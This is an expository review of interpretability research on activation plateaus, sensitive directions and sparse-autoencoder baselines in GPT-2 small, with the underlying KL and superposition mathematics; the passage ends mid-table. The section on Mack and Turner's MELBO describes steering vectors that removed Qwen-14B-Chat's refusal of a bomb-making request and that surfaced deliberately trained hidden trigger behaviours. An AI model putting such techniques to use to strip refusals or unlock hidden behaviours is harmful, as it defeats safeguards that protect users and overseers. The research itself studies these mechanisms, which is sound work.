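# Sensitive directions and activation plateaus in transformer residual streams

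## How a model's response to a changed activation is measured

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next word. A small change to one of those vectors partway through the stack often barely affects the prediction. As the change grows in the same direction, the prediction at some point shifts abruptly. The region around the original vector where the prediction barely changes is called an activation plateau, and a direction in which a smaller change than usual causes the abrupt shift is called a sensitive direction.

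A direction with an unusually strong effect on the output may be one the model uses in its computation. A plateau may result from a mechanism that suppresses noise. Both inferences depend on how the experimenter changes the activation vector and what they measure afterwards.

### The residual stream and patching

Most of the early experiments used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers and works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token position it holds a vector of 768 numbers, which starts as a code for the token plus a code for its position. In each layer, attention heads first add an update computed from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, adds another computed from this position alone. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive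 Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives this account and credits it to Elhage and colleagues (2021). After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

An activation here is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position, which in GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers. To measure the effect of changing it, a researcher runs the model twice on the same text. In the first run, the researcher records the activation and the output. In the second, the researcher replaces the activation with an altered copy, a technique called patching, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Since nothing else differs between the runs, any difference in the output comes from the alteration.

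Each token position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so changing an activation can affect later positions but not earlier ones. The last position is a natural place to intervene because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, it alone has access to the whole input, and its logits give the next-token prediction. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) altered the last position of ten-token prompts in the stream entering layer 1. Layers are numbered from 0, so the altered activation still passed through eleven layers. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) intervened on the stream entering layer 6, halfway through the model, and covered every position in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, about two million activations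 in all.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Why should directions matter at all? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes each concept it tracks (a feature) as a direction in activation space. Lee and Heimersheim write it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation, b a fixed offset, dᵢ the unit vector of feature i, and fᵢ(x) the strength of that feature in the current text.

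A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Superposition is the proposal that models fit in more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Such directions are plentiful in high-dimensional space. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, for example, typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value. However, projecting x onto dᵢ to read feature i then also picks up a little of every other active feature, which is called interference. With thirty other features active at strength 1, and random directions, the interference would typically be about 0.2. Interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

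The evidence for superposition in real language models is indirect. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) say it is mainly the success of sparse autoencoders. Giglemiani and colleagues call the idea that all features are directions speculative.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network trained to recover the sum above from data. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of non-negative numbers called latents, most of them zero. There are many more latents than the activation has dimensions. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction, then adds the results and a fixed offset to produce a reconstruction, SAE(x). Training favors reconstructions close to x that use few latents. L0 is the average number of latents active (nonzero) at once; it was 30.9 in one of the GPT-2 small SAEs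 that Lee and Heimersheim examined closely. A low L0 makes the decomposition easier to read but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

The vector SAE(x) − x is the reconstruction error. Its length measures the distance between x and its reconstruction, but errors of the same length can change the model's prediction by different amounts. Researchers therefore also patch SAE(x) into the model in place of x and measure how much the prediction changes. This treats the reconstruction error as a perturbation of x, so they can compare its effect with that of any other perturbation of the same length.

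### Two ways to move an activation

The simplest perturbation is a straight one. From a base activation x, the experimenter moves a distance α along a unit vector d:

x → x + αd

Lee and Heimersheim varied α from 0 to 101. For comparison, two activations from different places in the text were 81.59 apart on average at their layer. Giglemiani and colleagues took 100 steps of 0.5, for a total of 50, because this is comparable to the typical length of an activation at layer 1, about 56.

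A straight move usually changes the length of the activation as well as its direction. Going 50 units at right angles to a vector of length 56 leaves a vector of length 75, a third longer, and the response then mixes the effect of the new direction with the effect of the extra length. The second kind of perturbation avoids this by rotating the activation:

a → cos(α) a + sin(α) |a| d

Here a is the base activation, |a| is its length, d is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and α is now an angle instead of a distance. The squared length of the result is (cos²α + sin²α)|a|² = |a|² for every α. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use this form, which they take from earlier plateau experiments. If the direction of interest isn't perpendicular to a, they first subtract its component along a.

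Rotation also shrinks the component along the base activation, to half its original size at 60 degrees and to zero at 90. A straight move at right angles to the base activation leaves that component unchanged and adds a perpendicular one. The difference hardly matters for small changes, because a rotation by a small angle α (in radians) is nearly a straight move of length α|a|. It might matter for large ones, so a result that holds under both kinds of perturbation is stronger evidence than one that holds under only one. Choosing d is a separate problem, which the early comparisons with random directions got wrong.

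### What to measure downstream

The most direct response is the change in the next-token probabilities. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖p′) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

where p is the original distribution and p′ the one after the perturbation. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Lee and Heimersheim use it in this order, with the original prediction first.

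Alternatively, the researcher can compare the two runs' residual streams at a late layer, before the output. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two activation vectors. Cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, ignores their lengths. Giglemiani and colleagues measured L2 distance after GPT-2's last layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured it at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer behaves atypically, and repeated the analysis with cosine distance and KL. These measures can disagree. L2 distance counts every change in the late activation, including changes that don't affect the next-token prediction.

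Each experiment yields a curve of response against perturbation size, and thousands of these curves must then be summarized in a few numbers. Giglemiani and colleagues used the step at which the curve is steepest to locate the jump, and the step at which L2 distance first passes 20 to gauge the plateau. Lee and Heimersheim instead averaged the KL over all two million activations, and they warn that a mean may oversimplify. This can happen because curves with sharp jumps at different distances average to a gentle slope.

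### The response to a very small perturbation

For small enough perturbations there is a formula for KL that needs no experiment. Write J for the Jacobian of the logits, the table of how fast each logit changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. A step of length α along d then shifts the logits by approximately

Δz ≈ αJd

The next step is from logits to KL. Let A(z) = ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), so that ln pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z). Put this into the definition of KL and the divergence becomes

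KL = A(z + Δz) − A(z) − Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ

The first derivatives of A are the probabilities pᵢ themselves. When one expands A(z + Δz) in powers of Δz, the first-order term is Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ, and the last term of the formula cancels it. What remains is the second-order term, whose coefficients are the second derivatives of A. These form the matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which statisticians know as the Fisher information of the softmax. So KL ≈ ½ ΔzᵀFΔz, and with the expression for Δz,

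KL ≈ ½ α² dᵀGd, where G = JᵀFJ

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) derives the formula in this form, and *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent version. G is the local sensitivity matrix. It differs from one activation to the next, and for GPT-2 small it is 768 by 768. G uses only first derivatives of the network, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that it gives the exact second derivative of KL at the unchanged activation. The network's curvature has no effect there because it is multiplied by the slope of KL, which is zero at that point.

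Multiplying out ΔzᵀFΔz gives Σᵢ pᵢΔzᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢΔzᵢ)², so dᵀGd is the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its probability. A perturbation that raises all logits equally has no effect on the prediction, and neither does one that only moves the logits of tokens with negligible probability. A direction produces a large KL only if it shifts the logits of plausible tokens by different amounts.

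For example, if only two tokens are possible and they start out equally likely, a perturbation that widens the gap between their logits from 0 to s gives an exact KL of ln cosh(s/2), while the formula gives s²/8.

| Shift in logit gap | Probability of the favoured token | Exact KL (nats) | KL by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4.31 | 12.5 |

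Increasing the shift from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the KL by 96, after which the growth slows. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives an exact identity that explains this pattern. The KL adds up the variance of the logit shifts along the whole path, and that variance shrinks as one token takes nearly all the probability. At large shifts, each further unit of logit gap adds about half a nat. The curve is therefore flat at first, then steep, then straight, even though the logits move at a constant rate.

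KL can't be negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so its curve starts with zero slope in any smooth network, trained or not. Cosine distance also starts out quadratic. L2 distance instead grows in proportion to α from the start, because to first order the late activation shifts by α times a fixed vector. Giglemiani and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, where the L2 curves before the jump were straight lines of varying slope rather than flat. A plateau in L2 distance is therefore a shallow line that later turns steep. A flat start in KL is not by itself evidence of a plateau, so researchers have to rule out an artefact of the measure, for instance by also checking L2 distance.

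G also shows how much sensitivity differs between directions. Its 768 eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the value of dᵀGd along it. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ² over the eigenvalues λ, gives a rough count of the directions that account for the sensitivity. It is 768 if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 small at four layers and found ratios between roughly 6 and 34, so the most sensitive direction produces at least 22 times the KL of an average random direction at the same small length. Shafran and Geva found median ratios between 23 and 47, or about one percent of the dimensions, in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They also found that the sensitive directions changed with the context.

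It is less clear how far from the base activation the formula holds. Wang and colleagues prove a radius within which it is reliable, but that radius is very conservative: in small synthetic networks, the steps they used exceeded it by a median factor of 239. Shafran and Geva tested the formula with 64 random directions and strengths from 0.3 to 128, and report that predicted and observed KL agree closely. But they give the strengths as absolute lengths, and activations differ in length between models and layers, so it is hard to convert the strengths into fractions of the activation's length. The formula covers only the start of the curve, because G is computed from derivatives at the base activation, which carry no information about a sharp jump further out.

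## Spring 2024: the first comparisons of learned and random directions

In March and April 2024, researchers on three unrelated projects compared the effects of learned and random directions. Wes Gurnee wanted to know how faithfully sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reproduce a model's activations, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wanted to know whether a model uses the latents that an SAE finds. Andrew Mack and Alex Turner were looking for a way to bring out behaviors that a model doesn't normally show. In all three projects, the random directions had much less effect than the learned ones.

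### SAE reconstructions against random noise

SAE training usually penalizes the squared length of the reconstruction error and the sum of the latents' values. The second penalty, called the L1 penalty, is meant to keep few latents active. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) pointed out that both quantities are proxies that are easy to optimize. Researchers want an SAE to find the variables the model computes with. If it has found them, replacing x with SAE(x) should barely change the model's prediction, so he measured the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the replacement.

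A KL value means little on its own, since almost any change to x alters the prediction somewhat. For comparison, Gurnee therefore also substituted a random point at the same distance from x:

x → x + εu, where ε = |SAE(x) − x|

Here u is an isotropic random direction, meaning that every direction is equally likely.

He used GPT-2 small and residual-stream SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained, with 32 latents for every dimension of the stream (about 24,600 per SAE). Over two million tokens, he replaced the activations at every position of one layer at a time. The SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL as the random points, depending on the layer. They also raised the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token) two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values had shifted upward, so these averages weren't due to a few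 extreme cases.

Gurnee then checked two less interesting explanations. One was that reconstructions tend to be too short, because the L1 penalty pulls the latents' values down. But rescaling x to the length of SAE(x) produced almost no KL, and stretching SAE(x) to the length of x raised the KL slightly. So the damage came from the reconstruction's direction, not its length.

The other possibility was that SAE errors at neighboring positions resemble one another and add up, while independent random errors don't. To rule this out, Gurnee altered only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 texts. The KL was lower for every kind of substitution, but the SAE reconstruction still caused more than twice as much KL as the random point at that token and, except at layer 11, at the next one.

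The gap varied widely, however. For each of a handful of activations at layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random points and compared their KLs with that of the SAE reconstruction. Many reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, but many others were much worse. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, though the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones. With SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

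Gurnee didn't know why this happened, but he listed several possible explanations. The L1 penalty discourages an SAE from representing features that are active most of the time, so it may leave some of them out. Some features may not be linear. The SAEs may have needed more training, or GPT-2 may be unusual. The first possibility on his list was that isotropic noise is a bad baseline. He asked readers to imagine a space of 1000 dimensions in which most activations lie within 500 and the rest have little effect on the model's output. Part of a random noise vector would then lie in dimensions that matter little.

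The formula for small perturbations, KL ≈ ½α²dᵀGd, gives an estimate of how much this could explain. Suppose GPT-2 responds equally to k of its 768 dimensions and not at all to the others. On average, only k/768 of a random perturbation's squared length lies in those k dimensions, so an error of the same length lying entirely within them causes 768/k times as much KL. This ratio is 2 in Gurnee's example, and a ratio of 4.5 requires k to be about 170. Real sensitivity doesn't divide so neatly, and SAE errors may be too long for the formula to be accurate. Still, the low participation ratios that Wang and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small imply that sensitivity is far more uneven than this calculation assumes. An SAE error could therefore cause several times as much KL as isotropic noise just by lying somewhat more in the dimensions the model uses.

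Some readers of the post also suspected the baseline. Another reader, who had co-written a post on how networks might compute with features in superposition, took the result as tentative evidence *for* SAEs. This reader argued that if an SAE has found the true feature directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its error is concentrated on a few features that the model uses, whereas random noise is spread thinly over all the features and later layers may filter it out. Gurnee found the basic argument sensible but too simple, because it implies that nearly every SAE reconstruction should be much worse than random, and many weren't.

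### Removing a feature and doubling it

After Gurnee measured the effect of SAE reconstruction errors, Lindsey measured the effect of the latents themselves in *How Strongly do Dictionary Learning Features Influence Model Behavior?*, a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He worried that latents might look meaningful to people without being the abstractions the model computes with.

Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, he sampled cases in which it was active and either set its value to 0 (ablation) or doubled it. He then ran the rest of the model and recorded the average increase in loss. As a control, he perturbed the activation in random directions. The model responded to the latents' values significantly more than chance would predict, and Lindsey concluded that the latents are "high-leverage 'levers'"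 on the output.

According to Giglemiani and colleagues, he also found that ablating a latent hurt the model's performance significantly more than doubling it did, and that dampening latents changed the output distribution almost as much as ablating them.

It isn't obvious that ablation should be worse than doubling. Let f be the latent's value and d its unit direction. If the rest of the activation stays the same, the two changes are

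ablation: x → x − fd

doubling: x → x + fd

Ablation removes a feature's contribution to the activation and doubling adds the same amount again, so the two move the activation the same distance in opposite directions. For small steps they should cause the same KL, because reversing the sign of d leaves dᵀGd unchanged. Lindsey measured loss, but the average increase in loss equals the KL if the model's original probabilities are accurate, so roughly the same symmetry should apply. A large difference between the two effects means that the steps were too long for the small-perturbation formula, and that the sign matters beyond its range.

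This was an early clue to a problem with comparisons between directions. A perturbation may have a large effect because its direction is important to the model, or because it removes part of the base activation. Isotropic random directions remove very little, since they are nearly perpendicular to the base activation. Moving from a base activation x toward another activation y removes more, because the direction y − x contains −x. This weakens all the features in x at once, much like partly ablating them. Lee and Heimersheim later drew this connection to Lindsey's result when they corrected the random baseline.

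Lindsey called isotropic noise arguably a weak baseline, because activations vary more in some dimensions than in others and an SAE trained to reconstruct them probably places its latents in the dimensions that matter most. He therefore added a control that he considered stronger, along with several structured perturbations of the same length as the ablation. Lee and Heimersheim still group his experiment with Gurnee's as relying on isotropic noise. The results were preliminary, and Anthropic asked readers to treat everything in the update like early experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

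### Searching for vectors with a large effect

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) searched for directions with a large effect and then looked at what those directions did, instead of testing the effect of directions that an SAE had already found. They abbreviate the problem as MELBO, and later papers use that name for the method.

The method learns a vector θ of fixed length R. The experimenter adds θ to the residual stream at an early layer, the source layer, and compares the activations at a later target layer with those of the unaltered model. Training looks for the θ that makes them differ most:

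maximize Σᵢ ( Σₜ |Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)|ᵖ )^(1/q), subject to |θ| = R

Zᵢₜ(θ) is the target-layer activation for prompt i at token position t when θ is present, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without it. The exponent p is usually 2. A higher value such as 4 favors vectors that cause large changes at a few positions over those that cause moderate changes at many. The exponent q, usually 1 or equal to p, only reshapes the objective. The formula does not refer to a particular behavior, and a single prompt is enough to train on.

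Training starts from a random vector and uses gradient ascent with AMSGrad, a variant of the common Adam optimizer. Mack and Turner suggest layer 8 as the source, a target eight layers before the end of the model, and lengths R between 0.1 and 10. The objective has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different vectors. One can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which they found useful for getting varied behaviors from larger models. A random starting vector usually changes the later layers very little, so with a high p the objective is almost flat at the start. Setting q equal to p helps to amplify the gradient.

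If the length R was too small, nothing happened, and if it was too large, the model produced gibberish. For most examples, Mack and Turner found a length in between at which learned vectors led to fluent text that differed in substance from the model's usual answer. They found no such length for random vectors. At the lengths that worked for learned vectors, random ones at most got the model to rephrase its usual answer. From this they proposed that a vector with an abnormally large effect for its length must be important, because later layers evidently use it.

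Mack and Turner's best evidence that such vectors have a meaning is that the effects carry over to new prompts. They trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, a chat model with 14 billion parameters, using a single request for bomb-making instructions that the model normally refuses. One of the vectors made the model answer as if the question were about the video game Minecraft. With the same vector added, the model answered a question about how to tame a cat by recommending raw fish and explaining which mouse button to press. It interpreted every ambiguous question they tried as being about Minecraft. Another vector had the same effect for Dungeons and Dragons. Other vectors removed the refusal, and subtracting one of these made the model refuse harmless requests, such as how to tie one's shoes. If a vector merely disrupted the processing of one prompt, subtracting it would be unlikely to produce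 the opposite effect so predictably.

Mack and Turner measured this kind of generalization on arithmetic. They gave the small base model Qwen-1.8B a prompt that led it to answer a multiplication problem without intermediate steps. Of 32 vectors trained on this prompt, 7 caused the model to write out its reasoning. One of these raised accuracy on versions of the problem with other numbers from 11% to 63%. In another experiment, they first trained hidden behaviors into the model, such as saying it loved cheese whenever certain numbers appeared. Vectors trained on a single prompt without those numbers brought out the hidden behaviors, except for a subtler one in which the model swapped addition for multiplication.

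Not every vector with a large effect was interpretable. Most of the 32 vectors trained on the bomb prompt only produced rephrased refusals, although all 32 were trained with the same objective. The fantasy vectors also caused some errors. With the Minecraft vector, the model gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf, while without it the model correctly said that wolves in the game want bones. A behavior also doesn't necessarily correspond to a single direction. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a later project that started from a MELBO vector, identified hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors with very similar effects. Even so, the vectors were promising enough that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used MELBO directions as candidate features in 2026.

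For very small R, with p = 2 and q = 1, the best θ is the top eigenvector of a matrix much like G, except that it measures change at the target layer instead of the output. A reader asked whether computing eigenvectors could replace the training. Mack had tried the first few on the bomb prompt with Qwen-1.8B, and they didn't do anything interesting at any length. On that prompt at least, the directions with the greatest effect at very small distances weren't the ones that changed the model's behavior at larger distances.

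### Isotropic noise as the common yardstick

By May 2024, SAE latents appeared to be unusually sensitive directions, and SAE reconstruction errors appeared to be unusually harmful. The first finding counted in favor of SAEs and the second against them. That October, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) still cited Gurnee's result on reconstruction errors as evidence that SAE errors are pathological.

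Yet both findings rested largely on the observation that a direction from an SAE changes the output more than isotropic noise of equal length. Gurnee and Lindsey had each raised the possibility that isotropic noise is unusually weak. If so, both latents and errors would change the output more than the noise, whether or not the SAE has found the model's own variables. In July, Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (2024) compared isotropic directions with random ones that match the mean and covariance of real activations, and found the model much less sensitive to the isotropic ones.

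## July 2024: the error-correction prediction and the first plateau measurements

Heimersheim and Mendel came across the weakness of isotropic noise while testing whether GPT-2 removes interference between features. In a network with superposition, this interference could build up from layer to layer unless the network removes it. Mendel and three co-authors had worked out in theory how a network could remove it. If GPT-2 does something similar, small random changes to an activation should barely affect its output, and Heimersheim set out to test this prediction.

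### Computing with overlapping features

Most early work on superposition studied how many features a network can store. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a network can also compute with features while they overlap. In their model, each feature is a property of the input, and its value fₖ is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. The activation a is therefore the sum of the directions of the features that are present. It has d dimensions, and at most s features are present at once, with s much smaller than d.

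A later layer can only use a feature if it can read the feature's value from the activation. Hänni and colleagues therefore require that each feature have a read-off vector rₖ such that, on every input,

|rₖ · a − fₖ| < ε

Here ε limits the interference in the reading. This definition is stricter than the usual one, which counts a feature as linearly represented if a flat boundary separates the activations that have it from those that don't. Activations can lie arbitrarily close to such a boundary, and the next layer may then be unable to combine the feature with another one.

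The computation they study is the logical AND of every pair of features. A single neuron can compute one of these with the common activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x):

ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

The AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Computing each AND with its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features, one for each pair. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it activates whenever at least two of them are present. They estimate the AND of two features by averaging over the neurons connected to both. Other features in those subsets sometimes add to a neuron's value, but so few features are present at once that the average stays close to the right answer. This takes far fewer neurons than there are pairs, even if the input features overlap.

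Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights is very likely to represent all these ANDs without any training. So a concept may be readable from a model's activations even though no later layer uses it. They conclude that one should be careful in judging how many SAE latents a model uses, a concern Lindsey also had.

### How errors grow and how rounding removes them

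This way of computing every AND comes from an earlier post by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. They suggested that stacking several such layers might run a larger logical circuit, but warned that the errors would probably spread and eventually become unmanageable. They left the remedy for later work.

A single AND neuron shows how this happens. Suppose that both of its inputs read too high by a small amount e. If both features are present, the output is

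ReLU((1 + e) + (1 + e) − 1) = 1 + 2e

and if only one is present, the output is 2e instead of 0. In both cases the error has doubled. An error of 0.05 could thus grow to 0.8 after four layers, and by then the next layer can hardly tell an absent feature from a present one. This is the worst case, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel, and if neither feature is present the neuron outputs exactly 0. Still, Hänni and colleagues found that errors in the plain stacked network can grow exponentially with depth.

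Their remedy is to insert a layer that rounds values after each layer that computes ANDs. It uses the function

round(x) = 3 [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

which is 0 for every x up to 1/3 and 1 for every x from 2/3 on. In between, it rises in a straight line with slope 3. Shifted copies of this function add up to a staircase from −2 to 2, which turns any value within 1/3 of one of these integers into exactly that integer. An error smaller than 1/3 therefore disappears, while a difference between two values on the sloping part triples.

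There are more features than neurons, so the layer links each feature to a small random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign for each link. It reads the features from the incoming activation, adds +1 or −1 to the linked neurons for every feature that is present, and rounds the total on each neuron. The rounding fails if the noise on a neuron exceeds 1/3, or if three or more of the features present share a neuron and push its total beyond the staircase. Hänni and colleagues prove that neither problem does much damage if the incoming interference is small enough and few features are present.

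The output still contains some interference because the features share neurons. Reading one feature picks up roughly √(s/d) from the others, up to a logarithmic factor. This amount doesn't depend on the size of the incoming error, as long as that error was within the limit. Each rounding layer therefore brings the interference back down to about the same level, so it no longer accumulates with depth. With such layers, a network of width d can run logical circuits with about d^1.5 features per layer, up to logarithmic factors, and the depth of the circuit can be any fixed power of its width. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), written at the same time, gives the first lower bounds on the resources that such computation needs.

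These theorems describe what happens as networks become very large, and GPT-2 small is probably too small for this particular construction. If it had 768 neurons per layer, 50 features present at once, and 24,600 features in all (as many as the latents in the SAEs that Gurnee tested), each neuron would be linked to about 125 features. The interference from reading them would typically total 2.9, more than eight times the allowed 1/3. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had expected real models to differ from their constructions in important ways for this kind of reason. The theory also assumes that features are yes-or-no and rarely present, while features in real models may take continuous values or be present most of the time. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

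A test on GPT-2 can therefore only provide evidence about the general idea that later layers suppress small unwanted amounts of a feature and respond once the amount passes a threshold.

### What this predicts for GPT-2

A rough calculation shows how thresholds would lead to plateaus. Suppose 50 features of length 1 are present, pointing in random directions in a 768-dimensional space. The interference on an absent feature then has a standard deviation of about √(50/768) ≈ 0.26. A threshold at 0.5, halfway between absent (0) and present (1), is about two standard deviations above zero.

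A threshold of two standard deviations is low enough that about 2.5% of the absent features would exceed it by chance, or around 600 out of 24,600. The threshold works much better when fewer features are present. Giglemiani and colleagues found about 21 active latents in a typical activation at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, counting only activations that the SAE reconstructed well. With 21 features, the noise falls to 0.17 and the number of false alarms to about 30. A trained network could reduce the noise further by choosing better directions than random ones.

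A perturbation of length 1 in a random direction typically changes the reading of any one feature by only 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. Even the best aligned of 24,600 features changes by only about 0.15, so a random perturbation needs a length of about 3.4 to raise any absent feature by 0.5. Along the feature's own direction, a length of 0.5 is enough. The base activation has a length of about √50 ≈ 7.1 in these units, so, ignoring existing interference, random noise nearly half as long could leave every absent feature below the threshold.

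If this is right, a real activation should lie on a plateau, because its features are clearly present or clearly absent and a random perturbation changes each of them too little to matter. A random vector isn't a sum of a few features, so many of its readings should lie between 0 and 1, and even a small perturbation could push some of them across a threshold. Plateaus should therefore be much weaker or missing around random vectors.

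Thresholds also imply that the model should respond to a perturbation at a smaller size if it is concentrated on a few features than if it is spread over many. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by moving toward other real activations, but Lee and Heimersheim later corrected the random baseline, which put that result in doubt. A more direct test of feature directions came only in 2026.

The claim that a random direction spreads over many features is hard to check. When Heimersheim fed random directions into an SAE, between 10 and 20,000 latents became active, most often around 30. He called this messy and wasn't sure that an SAE's encoder was the right tool for the question.

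### The plateau experiment

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They changed the residual stream at the last token, just before layer 1, a setup that Giglemiani and colleagues later adopted. They started from either real activations or covariance-matched random ones, which are vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. In both cases they moved toward other covariance-matched random activations, so any difference in the response should be due mainly to the starting point.

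The experiments moved the base activation in a straight line by up to its own length, or rotated it by 0 to 180 degrees. Rotating a real activation barely changed the KL divergence until about 40 degrees, whereas rotating a random one increased it right away. The pattern was the same for straight-line moves, and when the effect was measured by L2 distance or cosine similarity late in the model instead of KL divergence.

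Forty degrees is a large change. The activation keeps 77% of its length along the original direction and gains a perpendicular component 64% as long as the original vector. For an activation of typical length, 56, the shift is about 38 units. Giglemiani and colleagues measured an average distance of about 40 between activations from unrelated texts at the same place in the model, and Heimersheim and Mendel put the typical distance at about 50. So GPT-2 tolerates random changes nearly as large as the difference between unrelated texts. The rough calculation above also allowed for noise of roughly this size, but it leaves out too much to be a quantitative prediction.

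To illustrate the plateaus, Heimersheim and Mendel also measured KL across the plane through three real activations. KL was flat around each activation, with steeper slopes between them. The plot's vertical scale was wrongly normalized, so it shows only the general shape.

The random base activations are a limited control because they are only guaranteed to match real activations in mean and covariance. Heimersheim and Mendel hadn't matched their lengths either. Heimersheim wrote that the result only shows that GPT-2 behaves strangely when its activations are unlike any it normally produces. This agrees with the theory but could have many other explanations. In their own paper, Hänni and colleagues called the plateaus "weak evidence" for error correction.

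### Would any good model have plateaus?

Lawrence Chan, who had co-written the theory paper with Mendel, offered one such explanation in a comment on the July report. He argued that plateaus should appear even in a model without superposition, given two ordinary assumptions. The first is that the model behaves correctly on normal text, and that correct behavior doesn't change much under small variations of the input. The second is that the model stores information along particular directions and reads it along those directions to produce its output.

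Chan's example was a multiple-choice exam question preceded by five solved examples. Swapping in different examples changes the activations a little but not the right answer. A model that answers correctly must therefore produce similar outputs over a range of similar activations. Training doesn't require stable outputs for activations far from any that occur in normal use. As for sensitive directions, most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to the ones the model reads, so a random perturbation has little effect on what it reads. Chan concluded that the experiments mainly confirmed that the measurements worked. They didn't favor one theory of superposition over another.

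Heimersheim agreed that his results couldn't show whether GPT-2 uses superposition. He had assumed that it does and wanted to test the error correction. But he didn't think Chan had explained the plateaus. A correct model must be insensitive to small variations, but that doesn't explain how the layers make it insensitive.

The assumption about reading directions doesn't answer that question either. If a perturbation is nearly perpendicular to everything the model reads, its effect is small but still grows in proportion to the perturbation unless some later step is nonlinear. The reading directions are also the same for real and random base activations, so Chan's explanation of the contrast between them must rest on the assumption of correct behavior. That assumption covers variations that occur in real text, such as different solved examples. The same stability plausibly extends to random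 directions, but correct behavior on text doesn't guarantee it.

Heimersheim considered three ways the output could stay stable. First, the perturbation might change the probabilities but not the top answer, because that answer started far ahead, though he didn't think KL would look flat in that case. Second, the perturbation might reach the last layer at full size but lose its effect when the model turns the activation into probabilities. Third, the layers between the perturbed layer and the last one might keep the perturbation small.

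To check whether the final steps caused the difference between moving toward real activations and moving toward random ones, he applied the perturbation just before the twelfth and last layer instead of just before the second. The difference disappeared, so the conversion to probabilities alone couldn't have caused it. He didn't report the same test for real and random starting points, so this result is evidence only about directions.

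Heimersheim thought the most likely explanation was that the layers in between keep perturbations to normal activations small. He added that many mechanisms could do this, including one as simple as a ReLU neuron outputting nothing until its input passes a threshold. So explaining the plateaus still seemed to require some form of error correction, though not necessarily the form in the theory. Chan's argument and the theory of computation in superposition can both be right, because the first gives a reason why training would favor stable outputs and the second describes one mechanism that could provide them. The plateau experiment doesn't distinguish superposition from the other ways a model could be stable, because all of them would produce plateaus around real activations.

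### How much of the plateau comes from the output

The final steps affected the shape of the curves more than Heimersheim's test suggested. Giglemiani and colleagues applied the perturbation even later, after the last layer, where only the conversion to logits and probabilities remains. The KL still stayed low at first and then rose sharply, although no later layer could correct an error. They suspected that KL, or the softmax, produced the step.

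For example, suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, and the first token's logit is 5 higher than the second's, which gives the first a probability of 99.3%. Suppose also that a perturbation reduces this lead at a constant rate.

| Reduction of the lead, in logits | Probability of the first token | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.005 |
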